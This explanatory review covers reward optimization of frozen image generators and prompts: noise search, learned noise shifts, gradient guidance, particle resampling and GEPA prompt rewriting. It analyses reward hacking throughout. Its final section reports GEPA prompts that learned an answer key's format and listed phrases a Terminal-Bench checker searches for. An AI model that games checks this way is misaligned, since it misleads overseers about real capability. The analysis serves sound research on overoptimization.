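Gradient updates can also get stuck. In *CARINOX*, Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues (2025) ran ReNO on SD-Turbo with a single reward model and found that objects named in the prompt could still be missing after repeated updates. The outcome depended heavily on the starting noise. Best-of-n also failed when none of its candidates was right. Their own method optimizes several random starts, using reward models chosen for their agreement with human judgments, and keeps the best result. On a benchmark of complex prompts, it raised SD-Turbo's average score from 0.39 to 0.57.

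### Training a network to choose the noise

Even 20 seconds per picture is too slow for many uses. In *Noise Hypernetworks*, largely the same group (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) moved the search into a single training stage. They trained a helper network f that takes the random noise z and the prompt and outputs a shift f(z). The frozen generator then makes its picture from z + f(z). Shin and colleagues train a network for the same role with reinforcement learning, but this helper learns directly from the reward's gradient.

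The helper is the generator's own network with a LoRA adapter. The adapter is active only while the helper computes the shift, and the pass that generates the image uses the original weights. The shift is zero at the start of training, so the system initially behaves exactly like the base model.

The training objective starts from the reward-tilted distribution. Let p₀ be the usual Gaussian distribution of the noise, and tilt it by the reward of the picture that each noise vector produces:

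q*(z) = p₀(z) · exp( r(g(z)) ) / Z.

All noise vectors that produce the same picture get the same factor, so the picture's total probability is multiplied by that factor too. Passing noise from q* through the frozen generator therefore gives exactly the reward-tilted distribution of pictures, with β equal to 1.

Let q be the distribution of the helper's shifted noise. Its KL divergence from the target is

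D(q‖q*) = D(q‖p₀) − E[ r(g(z + f(z))) ] + ln Z,

where E is the average over random z. The last term is constant, so training has to keep D(q‖p₀) small while raising the average reward. If the map from z to z + f(z) is one-to-one, the divergence is

D(q‖p₀) = E[ z·f(z) + ½‖f(z)‖² − ln|det(I + J)| ].

The first two terms compare the Gaussian density at z with the density at z + f(z). J is the matrix of derivatives of f, and the determinant measures how much the shift stretches or squeezes the space around z. Stein's lemma, a form of integration by parts for Gaussians, says that the average of z·f(z) equals the average of tr J, the sum of J's diagonal entries. This gives

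D(q‖p₀) = E[ ½‖f(z)‖² + tr J − ln|det(I + J)| ].

When J is small, the last two terms nearly cancel. Eyring and colleagues drop them, which leaves a loss that is easy to compute:

loss = E[ ½‖f(z)‖² − r(g(z + f(z))) ].

The helper therefore pays for the squared size of each shift and earns the reward of the picture.

### How the noise can limit the change in the pictures

A penalty on noise is useful only if it also restrains the pictures. The link is the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. If two distributions pass through the same function, the KL divergence between the outputs can't exceed the divergence between the inputs:

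D(pictures from q ‖ pictures from p₀) ≤ D(q‖p₀).

If we group the noise vectors by the picture they produce, the divergence between the two noise distributions equals the divergence between the picture distributions plus the average divergence between how the two noise distributions spread probability within each group. The second term can't be negative, so the picture distributions can't diverge more than the noise distributions do.

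Suppose four noise vectors are equally likely, and the first two give a cat and the last two a dog. A helper that changes their probabilities to 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 moves the noise distribution by 0.19 nats. Cats now appear 80 percent of the time, so the picture distribution also moves by 0.19 nats. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the noise distribution moves by 0.45 nats, but cats still appear 80 percent of the time, so the picture distribution moves by only 0.19 nats.

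This guarantee depends on the generator staying the same. A weight update can change the pictures completely while leaving the noise distribution exactly as it was. For few-step generators, the divergence between the distributions of pictures is also impractical to compute, because it requires the probability of each picture. A frozen generator has an advantage here because the calculation can use Gaussian noise instead of pictures, which is easier.

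The advantage is only as good as the calculation, and the training loss leaves out part of the divergence. Eyring and colleagues prove a limit on the omitted part in terms of the helper's Lipschitz constant L. If two noise vectors are some distance apart, their shifts differ by at most L times that distance. For L below 1, the omitted part is at most

d · ( −ln(1 − L) − L ).

With L = 0.1 and d = 16,384, the limit is about 88 nats. By comparison, best-of-n with 60,000 candidates can diverge from the base model by at most 10 nats.

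A helper that shrinks every noise vector by 10 percent, so that f(z) = −0.1z, reaches this limit. The penalty in the loss, ½‖f(z)‖², averages about 82 nats, which is less than half of the true divergence of about 170 nats. To guarantee an error below 1 nat, L would have to be about 0.011 or less.

The trained helper's error may be far smaller than the limit, but its training did not enforce even L < 1. Eyring and colleagues relied on the zero starting point and the penalty to keep the shifts gentle. The inequality is exact, but the loss doesn't provide a certified number to put into it.

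### The redness test and GenEval

Eyring and colleagues first tried a deliberately crude reward, which measured how much stronger a picture's red channel was than the average of its green and blue channels. They trained a helper for SANA-Sprint, a fast image generator with 0.6 billion parameters, on 30 prompts. For comparison, they fine-tuned the generator itself with LoRA on the same reward. They asked for a parrot, a dolphin, a train and a car, none of which had appeared in training, and checked the pictures with ImageReward, a model of human preferences.

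The helper made the pictures redder without a large drop in ImageReward. The fine-tuned generator's pictures became less recognizable as redness rose. At the helper's learning rate, fine-tuning led to pure red images after a few training steps, so the researchers used a tenth of that rate to show a gradual decline.

A more practical comparison used the same four reward models as ReNO and about 70,000 training prompts. The test was GenEval, a set of 553 prompts that specify objects and their number, colors and positions. An object detector checks the pictures, so GenEval is fairly independent of the reward models, but it measures little beyond whether the picture follows the prompt. The table gives the results for SANA-Sprint with one generation step per picture.

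| Method | What changes | GenEval score | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Nothing | 0.70 | 0.2 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Generator's weights | 0.67 | Not listed; one pass, like the base model |
| Noise helper | Starting noise, through a trained network | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| Prompt optimization | Prompt | 0.75 | 95 |
| Best-of-50 | Choice among pictures | 0.79 | 15 |
| ReNO | Starting noise, separately for each picture | 0.81 | 30 |

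The helper gained about half as much as ReNO while running 100 times faster. Every method that left the generator frozen improved on the base model, while fine-tuning made it worse. The gap widened when the generators used four steps per picture. The base model then scored 0.73, the fine-tuned model 0.62, and the model with the helper 0.77.

The fine-tuned generator was at a disadvantage, however. It trained on the same reward as the helper, but the helper was also penalized for every shift it made to the starting noise. Eyring and colleagues describe no KL penalty for the fine-tuned generator, on the grounds that one is hard to compute for such generators. The comparison therefore varied both where the training acted and whether a penalty limited it.

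The learning rate may also have hurt fine-tuning. In the GenEval comparison, fine-tuning used the same rate as the helper, ten times what it had needed in the redness test. That rate wasn't necessarily too high, since the two rewards differ in scale, but a lower rate or earlier stopping might have raised the score above 0.67. Reducing the width of the LoRA addition from 128 to 8 lowered the fine-tuned generator's score to 0.59, while a helper of that width only matched the base model.

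The helper mostly preserved the base model's variety. Across 50 random starts per prompt, its pictures were slightly more alike than the base model's, with an average similarity of 0.825 compared with 0.780. Eyring and colleagues consider the variety roughly the same. ReNO had made pictures more varied, although on different generators and prompts.

### When nearby noise gives a different picture

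Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, reject the idea that controlling the noise is enough. They show examples in which a tiny change to the starting noise produces a markedly different picture for the same prompt. They also analyze a toy generator that multiplies a number by θ at each step and adds fresh noise with variance σ². Two starting values, z₁ and z₂, then lead to two distributions of the final value. When θ is greater than 1, the KL divergence between these distributions after many steps is close to

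(θ² − 1) · (z₁ − z₂)² / (2σ²).

With θ = 10 and σ = 1, starting values only 0.2 apart give a divergence of about 2 nats, and increasing θ raises the divergence without limit. The toy generator is far simpler than a real one, so it proves only that small changes in noise don't guarantee small changes in output.

Zhai and colleagues ran DNO on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with DNO's noise penalty switched on and a reward for darkness. The pictures turned almost completely black, and in one case the white cat requested in the prompt disappeared. Tang and colleagues had reported better results for the penalty in a similar test. The difference may come partly from how strongly each group applied the penalty, which Tang and colleagues recommend tuning for each reward.

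The aesthetic score gives an even clearer case of overoptimization. DNO raised the average from 5.37 to 9.04 on prompts for 45 animals. Yet the AI judge GPT-4o preferred DNO's pictures to the base model's ordinary ones only 42 percent of the time, so by this measure the frozen generator did worse with heavy optimization than with none. The judge's instructions did penalize DNO's typical faults, since they told it to avoid oversaturated and unnatural pictures.

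MIRA, the method that Zhai and colleagues propose, penalizes changes in the picture instead. If z₀ is the original noise and z the optimized noise, the loss is

−r(x) + β · D( p(x|z) ‖ p(x|z₀) ),

where x is the picture. This divergence is too hard to compute, so they replace it with

E[ Σ σₜ² · ( ‖s(xₜ|z₀)‖² − ‖s(xₜ|z)‖² ) ].

The sum runs over the generation steps. At step t, xₜ is the partly finished picture, σₜ is the noise level, and s is the network's estimate of the direction that would make the picture more probable. The formula compares the sizes of these estimates in the original and optimized runs.

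Zhai and colleagues derive the formula as an upper bound on the divergence but don't establish how tight it is. Two very different pictures could also have equal sums, so a low value alone can't prove that little has changed. However, a separate test supports the method. The test used a standard distance between sets of images to compare each method's pictures with 900 pictures by the base model. The distance was 0.063 for MIRA and 0.281 for DNO.

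In a study on Stable Diffusion v1.5, 100 volunteers also preferred MIRA's pictures, choosing them over DNO's in 80.3 percent of comparisons. But MIRA had raised the aesthetic score only to 5.65, while best-of-50 reached 6.11. The volunteers were therefore comparing lightly optimized pictures with heavily optimized ones. Stopping DNO much earlier might have produced some of the same benefit.

The comparison is fairer for the darkness reward, where MIRA achieved about 84 percent of DNO's gain. GPT-4o preferred MIRA's pictures in 64 percent of those comparisons, which suggests that a penalty on the picture helps at similar levels of reward. MIRA's advantage among human judges was smaller on other generators. They preferred it to DNO 55.8 percent of the time on SDXL and to ReNO 63.4 percent of the time on SDXL-Turbo.

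### Why both theoretical claims can be true

The data processing inequality is compatible with MIRA's claim that a small change in a noise vector may not mean a small change in the picture. The inequality limits how much the distribution of pictures over many random draws can change when the noise distribution changes slightly, but it doesn't limit the effect of changing an individual vector.

Suppose a helper adds the same shift, of length 0.1, to every noise vector. This moves the noise distribution by 0.1²/2, or 0.005 nats. By the inequality, the distribution of pictures moves by no more than that, so no kind of picture can become more than 5 percentage points more common. But any particular picture may change entirely. A random start that used to give a cat may now give a dog, as long as roughly as many others change from dog to cat.

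The inequality gives no useful guarantee for a method that optimizes one noise vector, because a distribution that always returns the same vector has an infinite divergence from a Gaussian, however ordinary that vector looks. Tests such as the length check can show whether a vector resembles a random draw, but not whether the search selected it because it leads to a very rare picture. There are so many possible noise vectors that some typical ones may produce pictures that appear once in a billion random draws. Best-of-n would need around a billion candidates to find such a picture, whereas a gradient-based search may find one in 50 steps.

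This weakens the argument that a frozen generator with typical noise should be safe from hacking. Typical noise makes the generator less likely to fail on an unfamiliar input, but it doesn't remove the reward model's errors on pictures the generator can already make.

A helper network has an advantage because it changes a whole distribution of noise, so the inequality applies to it. But rare errors can occur even when the KL divergence is small, in pictures as in text, so the benefit depends on how small the divergence is and where the reward is wrong.

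### The same idea in robots

A diffusion policy generates a robot's movements from random noise, much as an image generator makes a picture, so choosing the noise can also steer a robot. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker et al., 2025) applies reinforcement learning to this noise. According to Eyring and colleagues, this adapts the robot efficiently while preserving the abilities it already had. As with images, a frozen policy can produce only movements that some noise vector leads to.

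### What a reviewer can check

The optimized noise is easy to store and replay. With the same weights, prompt and sampler settings, it reproduces the picture, apart from small rounding differences between computers. Replaying a DNO result also requires the noise from every generation step. A reviewer can generate a picture from the original noise and compare the two to see what the optimization changed.

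However, nobody could tell what turned a black duck white by looking at the 16,384 starting numbers. A log of the search is much more informative. In the duck example, it would show the color changing over the 50 steps and the value of the noise check falling almost to zero around step 20. That check can detect strange noise, but it would miss a hacked picture made from ordinary-looking noise.

A trained helper is harder to audit than a search, because there are no search steps to log. A developer can record how far the helper shifts each starting noise, but the reason for each shift lies in the helper's weights.

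## Guiding an image generator with reward gradients

Guidance corrects a picture while the image generator is still making it, so it usually needs only one full run per picture, whereas noise optimization needs many.

### How a guided step works

Partway through generation, a diffusion model holds a noisy picture x. Its network supplies a direction s(x) that would make the noisy picture more probable, and the sampler normally takes a small step that way. Reward guidance changes each step as follows:

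1. Estimate the finished picture. If the remaining noise has variance σ², the estimate is x̂ = x + σ² · s(x).
2. Score x̂ with the proxy reward r.
3. Work backward through the reward model and the network to get the score's gradient with respect to x.
4. Multiply the gradient by a strength λ, add it to s(x), and take the step.

The strength λ corresponds to 1/β in the reward-tilted distribution.

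Two older techniques are special cases. Both aim for pictures that match a label or prompt y, and both rest on Bayes' rule:

∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y | x).

The first term on the right is the network's ordinary direction, and the second is the guidance. Classifier guidance trains a classifier on noisy pictures to estimate p(y | x), then uses its gradient. Classifier-free guidance trains the generator both with and without prompts, and gets the guidance term by subtracting the direction without the prompt from the direction with it. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) treats both as reward guidance, where the reward is the log-probability of y given the finished picture. Tilting by this reward with λ = 1 gives exactly the pictures that match y.

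### How guidance can leave the realistic images

Realistic pictures are a tiny fraction of all possible combinations of pixel values. *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) models them as lying in a flat subspace, where each picture is described by many numbers but can vary in only a few directions. The paper examines a shortcut that skips the estimate x̂ and takes the reward's gradient at the noisy picture itself.

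The simplest failure occurs when the reward is linear and its gradient is perpendicular to the subspace. Suppose every training picture has two equally bright pixels, and the reward is the first pixel's brightness minus the second's. Every realistic picture then earns zero, but the gradient is (1, −1) everywhere, so the shortcut keeps making the first pixel brighter and the second darker. The network moves the picture back toward the subspace but doesn't fully cancel this change. For one noise schedule, Guo and colleagues proved that the average output ends up off the subspace by at least 8 percent of the minimum guidance strength, in units of the reward's gradient.

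Estimating the finished picture first avoids the problem. In the example, x̂ is an average of pictures with two equal pixels, so its pixels are also equal. Its reward is therefore always zero, and so is the gradient. Guo and colleagues proved that this look-ahead gradient stays inside the subspace however the data are distributed within it. The proof requires the subspace to be flat and the estimate to be exact. Real pictures don't meet the flatness condition, since the average of two sharp pictures is usually a blur.

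The same work suggests how freezing the network can limit optimization. In a simplified model, repeated guidance of a frozen network converged to a compromise between the reward and the training data. When Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned the network on its own guided samples, the average sample converged to the highest reward available in the subspace, provided the reward had a single peak of a suitable shape. The frozen network's compromise therefore protects against a bad reward, but it also limits how far a good reward can improve the samples.

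### Why unfamiliar pictures can score too highly

A reward model learns from ordinary finished pictures. Its training data hardly constrain the scores of very different pictures, so those scores may be far too low or far too high. A random unfamiliar picture may well score poorly, but following the gradient leads toward pictures that the model overrates. This can happen even if the model doesn't overrate unfamiliar pictures on average. Best-of-n has the same winner's curse, but gradient guidance reaches pictures farther from the ordinary ones.

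Guidance also needs scores before the picture is finished. Early in generation, x̂ averages over many possible pictures and looks blurry. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) note in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* that such pictures are often unlike the training images of CLIP and BLIP, two networks that compare images with text.

Experiments with Stable Diffusion v1.5 suggest that the way unfinished pictures are scored affects the final reward. The model was trained by reinforcement learning to maximize the score from the preference model HPSv2.1, with a second network scoring the unfinished pictures. When HPSv2.1 itself scored them, the final reward was 0.350. With a network that scored the noisy state directly, without first turning it into a picture, the reward was 0.391.

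### Overshooting the tilted distribution

Guidance can miss its target even when the reward is flawless. To sample from the reward-tilted distribution, the correction at a noisy picture x should be the gradient of

log E[ exp(λ · r(X)) | x ],

where E averages over all the finished pictures X that could follow from x. For a real generator this average is too expensive to compute, so programs estimate it from a few possible finished pictures, often just one.

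The exponential makes the exact average depend mostly on the best outcomes that are still possible. Early in generation, some of these are usually good, so the exact correction is small. An estimate based on one outcome ignores the others and applies a full-strength correction from the start.

Dandapanthula and Boffi calculated the effect in a setting simple enough for exact formulas. Their "pictures" are points on a plane, and the base model draws them from a normal distribution centered at the origin with variance 0.5 in each direction. The reward is minus the squared distance from a target 2.5 units from the origin, and λ is 3. The table shows what their formulas imply when the generator takes many small steps.

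| Distribution | Average position toward the target | Variance in each direction | Average reward | KL divergence from base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0.5 | −7.25 | 0 |
| Exact tilt | 1.88 | 0.125 | −0.64 | 4.2 |
| One-sample guidance | 3.07 | 0.025 | −0.38 | 11.5 |

One-sample guidance moves the average point past the target and leaves only a fifth of the correct variance. Its reward is 0.26 higher than the exact tilt's, but it moves 7.3 nats farther from the base model. With λ at 3, the penalty is a third of a point per nat, or about 2.4 points for the extra movement.

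Dandapanthula and Boffi call this reward hacking, but the reward in this example has no error to exploit, so the problem comes entirely from the sampling.

Reducing the guidance strength λ doesn't correct the error. At a λ of about 1.39, the variance is right, but the average is 2.23 instead of 1.88. Using more samples helps, but slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi proved that the output with k samples can differ from the one-sample output by at most a constant times √(ln k). Going from 8 samples to 4,096 would only double the correction this limit allows.

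Their remedy is to weaken the guidance while the outcome is still uncertain:

λₜ = λ / (1 + 2λv),

where v is the variance among the finished pictures that remain possible. In the example, v starts at 0.5 and falls to zero. The guidance strength therefore starts at 0.75, reaches 1 halfway through, and approaches 3 at the end. For a bell curve with equal variance in every direction and this type of reward, the damped schedule recovers the exact tilt at no extra computing cost. For real pictures v is unknown, so users have to tune the amount of damping.

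Dandapanthula and Boffi tried damping on FLUX.1-dev, an image generator with 12 billion parameters. They rewarded blueness in pictures of a fox wearing a sweater. Ordinary guidance washed the orange out of the fur, whereas damped guidance turned the sweater and background blue but left the fox orange. When they rewarded brightness in one corner, ordinary guidance removed the welder named in the prompt, but damped guidance kept the welder. They made only four pictures per setting and chose the strengths separately for each prompt, so the results illustrate the effect more than they measure it. Damping also does not correct errors in the reward model.

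### Choosing between distant kinds of picture

Damping corrects errors within a mode, which is a cluster of similar outputs, such as pictures with the same composition, but it does not solve the separate problem of choosing between modes. Guidance samples a finished picture that usually belongs to the mode the noisy picture is already heading for, so a much better mode farther away has almost no influence on the gradient.

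Dandapanthula and Boffi demonstrate this with two equally likely clusters of numbers, one around −5 and the other around 5. The reward is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. With λ at 5, 99.3 percent of samples from the exact tilt would be positive. But the reward's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so guidance does nothing. In their test, 50.2 percent of guided samples were positive.

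Applying best-of-n to several guided runs solves this. The chance that at least one of n runs is positive is 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, or 75 percent for two runs and 99.6 percent for eight. But best-of-n doesn't reproduce the tilt in general, because this chance depends on n and not on λ. If λ were 1.39, the tilt would give a positive number 80 percent of the time, but best-of-8 would give one 99.6 percent of the time.

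A test on FLUX.1-dev showed a similar pattern. The prompt described a diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE", and the reward came from a vision-language model's estimate of the probability that the word was clearly visible. The average probability was 0.78 without guidance, 0.63 with ordinary guidance and 0.83 with damping. Ordinary guidance therefore lowered the score it was optimizing, although the averages are uncertain with 20 pictures per method. Picking the best of 16 brought all three methods to between 0.90 and 0.91, so guidance added almost nothing when combined with selection.

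### Running many candidates and resampling them

Particle methods, also called sequential Monte Carlo, generate several candidate images, or particles, side by side. During generation, the program estimates what each finished image will look like, scores the estimate, then copies promising candidates and drops weak ones.

*Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025) combines this with reward gradients in a method called DAS (Diffusion Alignment as Sampling). Guidance proposes the next step for each candidate, and the program then calculates a weight that determines how likely the candidate is to survive. The weight rises if the step improved the predicted reward and falls if the base model would have been unlikely to take that step. This second factor corrects for errors in the guidance, and the results approach the exact tilted distribution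 as the number of candidates grows.

DAS also uses tempering, which gradually increases the reward's influence from zero. Like damping, this keeps unreliable early estimates from steering the picture too strongly. When Kim and colleagues optimized the aesthetic score without tempering, even 32 candidates produced pictures with low ImageReward scores. With tempering, 4 or 8 candidates were enough for both scores to be high. The generator's weights were frozen in both cases, so freezing them did not by itself prevent overoptimization.

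The main experiment used Stable Diffusion v1.5 to compare DAS with several kinds of fine-tuning and three plain guidance methods. Kim and colleagues optimized the aesthetic score in one set of tests and PickScore in another. They checked the pictures with two other models of human preferences and measured how varied the pictures were.

Fine-tuning generally reached high target scores but scored poorly on the other preference models and produced less varied pictures. Adding a KL penalty to AlignProp, one of the fine-tuning methods, didn't change this pattern. Plain guidance preserved variety but raised the target score much less. DAS matched or beat fine-tuning on the target score while keeping most of the variety and scoring well on the other models.

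A further test compares the methods at nearly equal proxy reward. Each method could query the aesthetic score only 1,024 times, so it had to learn an approximation of the score and optimize that. SEIKO, which fine-tunes the generator, reached an aesthetic score of 6.88, and DAS reached 6.77. But ImageReward was −0.31 for SEIKO and 1.25 for DAS, and the average visual difference between pictures was 0.51 for SEIKO and 0.66 for DAS. This is strong evidence for keeping the generator frozen in this setting, though ImageReward is also a learned model and has errors. Like best-of-n, DAS needs extra computation at every request to generate its candidates.

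Kim and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to mode-seeking. KL-penalized fine-tuning minimizes a divergence that heavily penalizes outputs the tilted distribution makes improbable, but penalizes missing one of several good clusters much less. The exact minimum would include every cluster, but in practice training can settle on a few.

Better training might therefore avoid the problem without freezing the weights. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) also attributes the problem to mode-seeking, as well as to brittle gradients from reward models. Its method searches for varied, high-scoring pictures at generation time and then trains the generator on them.

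### Steering candidates toward the best one

Repeated resampling can leave nearly all the surviving candidates descended from one or two ancestors. In October 2026, a different team, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment*, proposed steering the weaker candidates instead of deleting them. At selected steps, the program estimates every candidate's finished picture and finds the one with the highest reward. It then adds to each other candidate's direction

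(x̂_best − x̂) / σ²,

which pulls that candidate's estimated picture toward the best one. The leading candidate continues without guidance. The method uses the reward only to rank candidates, so it never follows the reward model's gradient.

The researchers tested the method on GenEval prompts with ImageReward as the proxy. They compared it with best-of-n and a particle method on three measures, using several generators and numbers of candidates. It had the best score or tied for it in 29 of 36 comparisons. The gains were larger on Stable Diffusion v1.5 than on SDXL, where the GenEval score sometimes fell slightly.

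Another comparison, also on Stable Diffusion v1.5, used the average quality of all four pictures made for each prompt. Universal Guidance, one of the comparison methods, uses reward gradients.

| Method | ImageReward (proxy) | CLIP score | GenEval | Seconds for four pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.001 | 0.271 | 0.426 | 7.1 |
| Best 4 of 5 pictures | 0.180 | 0.275 | 0.453 | 8.8 |
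| Universal Guidance | 0.326 | 0.262 | 0.355 | 58.4 |
| Best-of-N Guidance | 0.506 | 0.280 | 0.511 | 8.1 |

Universal Guidance showed the usual sign of reward hacking, since the proxy rose while both independent measures fell below the base model's. Best-of-N Guidance raised the proxy further and improved both independent measures, probably because it steers toward an image the generator was already making rather than in whatever direction raises the reward model's score. Gradients don't always do harm. DATE, another gradient method in the comparison, raised ImageReward to 0.364 and GenEval slightly, to 0.438.

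The timing of Best-of-N Guidance also needs tuning, because the estimated pictures are too noisy to rank if it acts too early, and the composition has already settled if it acts too late.

Guided generation is easier to inspect than optimized noise, because the estimate at every step is a picture. Someone looking through a log of these estimates could see when the fox's fur began to lose its color. If there are several candidates, the program can also log which ones it copied, dropped or steered toward.

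### KL penalties and several rewards in fine-tuning

Liang and colleagues looked for ways to reduce overoptimization when a model's weights are updated. In May 2026 they reported that image generators trained by reinforcement learning on GenEval alone learned to draw the required objects but simplify or omit the background. These pictures still earned full reward because GenEval doesn't check backgrounds.

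A KL penalty slowed the rise in reward, but when runs with and without it reached similar rewards, their pictures showed similar hacking. Liang and colleagues conclude that the penalty mainly delays hacking. They give no figures for this comparison, but it agrees with the language-model experiments of Gao and colleagues, in which a KL penalty acted much like early stopping. Leaving out a background may require little divergence from the base model, and the penalty would then do little to discourage it.

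The result doesn't cover every way of using a penalty. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* introduces a training method, designed to reduce overoptimization, that adds a KL penalty and also changes how training assigns credit to each generation step.

Liang and colleagues got better results by training on several rewards. When they added a human-preference reward to GenEval, the generator still included the required objects and produced richer scenes. Reward hacking started later and was less severe, but it could still dominate with enough training, so they also recommend stopping early.

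Each reward also rose less when it was combined with others. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, 300 rounds of training on GenEval alone raised the GenEval score from 0.20 to 0.98. With CLIP and HPSv2.1 added at equal weight, GenEval reached 0.92 and HPSv2.1 reached 0.31, compared with 0.36 when HPSv2.1 was the only reward. Some of the reduction in hacking may come from weaker optimization of each reward. A comparison at equal GenEval scores would show how much comes from the rewards correcting one another.

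### Would guidance gain as much from several rewards?

The argument for combining rewards doesn't depend on changing the weights. ReNO's results with four reward models suggest that it also holds for a frozen generator, at least when the search adjusts the noise.

Experiments show that guiding with several rewards at once is practical. Kim, Kim and Park used DAS to optimize weighted sums of the aesthetic score and CLIPScore. It achieved better combinations of the two than fine-tuning on an equally weighted sum or blending LoRA additions trained on each score separately. For a prompt that asked for classic cars, people and a dog, DAS consistently drew the dog when the aesthetic score's weight was below 0.9, while the fine-tuned models sometimes left it out. Best-of-N Guidance also produced a range of useful compromises between ImageReward and CLIP. Neither method needs retraining when the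 balance changes, whereas fine-tuning has to start again whenever the reward changes, as *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (2026) points out.

These experiments mostly measured the same scores they optimized, so they don't establish whether adding a reward delays hacking under guidance as much as it does in fine-tuning. Testing this would require increasing the guidance strength with one reward and then with several, and comparing independent judgments at equal proxy reward.

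Adding rewards also can't correct guidance's sampling errors. In the example with points on a plane, the average of two rewards with different targets is, up to a constant, the same kind of reward with its target at their midpoint. One-sample guidance overshoots this new target by the same 23 percent. Using several rewards can improve the target distribution, but guidance still needs damping, tempering or selection to reach it.

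## Prompt optimization on tasks with exploitable rewards

Unlike an optimized noise vector, an optimized prompt is text that a reviewer can read before anyone uses it. The search that produces the prompt can still exploit a flawed reward, so researchers have tested whether the exploit appears in the text and whether deleting that part stops the behavior.

### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced a prompt optimizer of the same name, short for Genetic-Pareto. It needs example tasks, a way of scoring answers, and a starting prompt, which can be a single sentence. Each round has five steps:

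1. Choose one prompt from a pool of candidates.
2. Run the frozen model with that prompt on a few example tasks, and record its reasoning, its answers and any comments from the scorer.
3. Show these records to a language model, which works out what went wrong and writes a new version of the prompt.
4. Run the new version on the same few tasks, and discard it unless its average score is higher.
5. Score a surviving prompt on a separate validation set and add it to the pool.

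When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average validation score.

The "Pareto" part is the rule for choosing a prompt in step 1. GEPA keeps the prompts that have the top score on at least one validation task, drops any that another prompt dominates, and picks at random among the rest, favoring those that have the top score on many tasks. A search that always edits the current best prompt can use its whole budget on one idea that it can't improve. On four tests with Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, GEPA's rule gained 12.4 points over the starting prompt, compared with 6.1 for always editing the best prompt.

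Most reinforcement learning reduces each attempt to a number. GEPA's editor also receives text, such as a compiler's error message or a list of the criteria an answer failed, and Agrawal and colleagues credit this text with letting GEPA learn from few attempts. But text that explains a score can also reveal the scorer's weaknesses, so it may help the search find an exploit.

### Results against reinforcement learning

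Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that generates several answers to the same problem and makes the above-average ones more probable. GRPO trained a LoRA adapter for Qwen3-8B, while GEPA changed only the prompts. The table gives test scores and the number of rollouts (scored attempts at a task). GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on every test.

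| Test | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that require several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
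| AIME-2025 (competition math) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA did better than GRPO on five of the six tests, though its lead on LiveBench-Math was negligible. More than half of its total lead came from HotpotQA, where GRPO gained only one point. Published GRPO runs often use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap. Training all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter gave a similar result.

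Nobody designed these six rewards to be exploitable, so the results show how much a new prompt can improve a frozen model's performance but provide little evidence about reward hacking.

Much of the gain may not require reflection. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) tested a much simpler search that repeatedly shows a language model a few random examples, asks it for a prompt, and scores that prompt, then keeps the best one. This is essentially best-of-n applied to prompts. With GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, the search matched GEPA's average of about 61 on the same six tests while using 55 percent fewer rollouts and costing 32 percent less. The tie came from a single run, and results varied by task. GEPA was six points better on HotpotQA, while the simple search made up the difference on instruction following and privacy. On HoVer, Chen reported an extended search with 7,068 rollouts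 because a small one had done poorly.

Chen also studied StablePrompt, which uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the prompts while the model that answers stays frozen. Removing the training changed classification accuracy by less than half a point and cut the cost to about a third. However, the trained model scored 1.8 points higher than the untrained one on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 2.3 points higher on open-ended generation tasks. Like Promptist, StablePrompt produces a readable prompt but adds newly trained weights to the system.

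Reflection helps more when the starting prompt is bad. *ESPO* (2026) started several optimizers from a deliberately misleading prompt that averaged 31 percent over seven datasets. MIPROv2, which searches without reflecting on failures, reached 44 percent, and GEPA, which does reflect on them, reached 71. Chen's search writes its prompts from examples, so a bad starting prompt might affect it less.

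GEPA can also fail to find a better instruction. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used it to try to make Qwen3-8B endorse users' actions in the same cases where people would. After about 8,000 scored attempts, no new instruction had beaten the original.

### Prompts that learn the test

Some gains fall between real improvement and hacking. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on MATH-500 from 85.2 to 90.8 percent. Part of the increase came from rules about matching the answer key's format, such as giving exact values instead of decimals, which turned near misses into exact matches. These rules are useful to someone who needs that format, but they don't make the model better at mathematics.

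A more obvious case comes from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests AI agents on command-line tasks. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) reports that GEPA expanded the agent's prompt from 5 lines to 195, adding lessons for individual test tasks with exact file paths and error messages. One lesson listed phrases that the automatic checker looks for in the output of a statistics program. Real runs of the program would normally print those phrases, so the lesson isn't necessarily an instruction to cheat, but it does show an agent what output to imitate.

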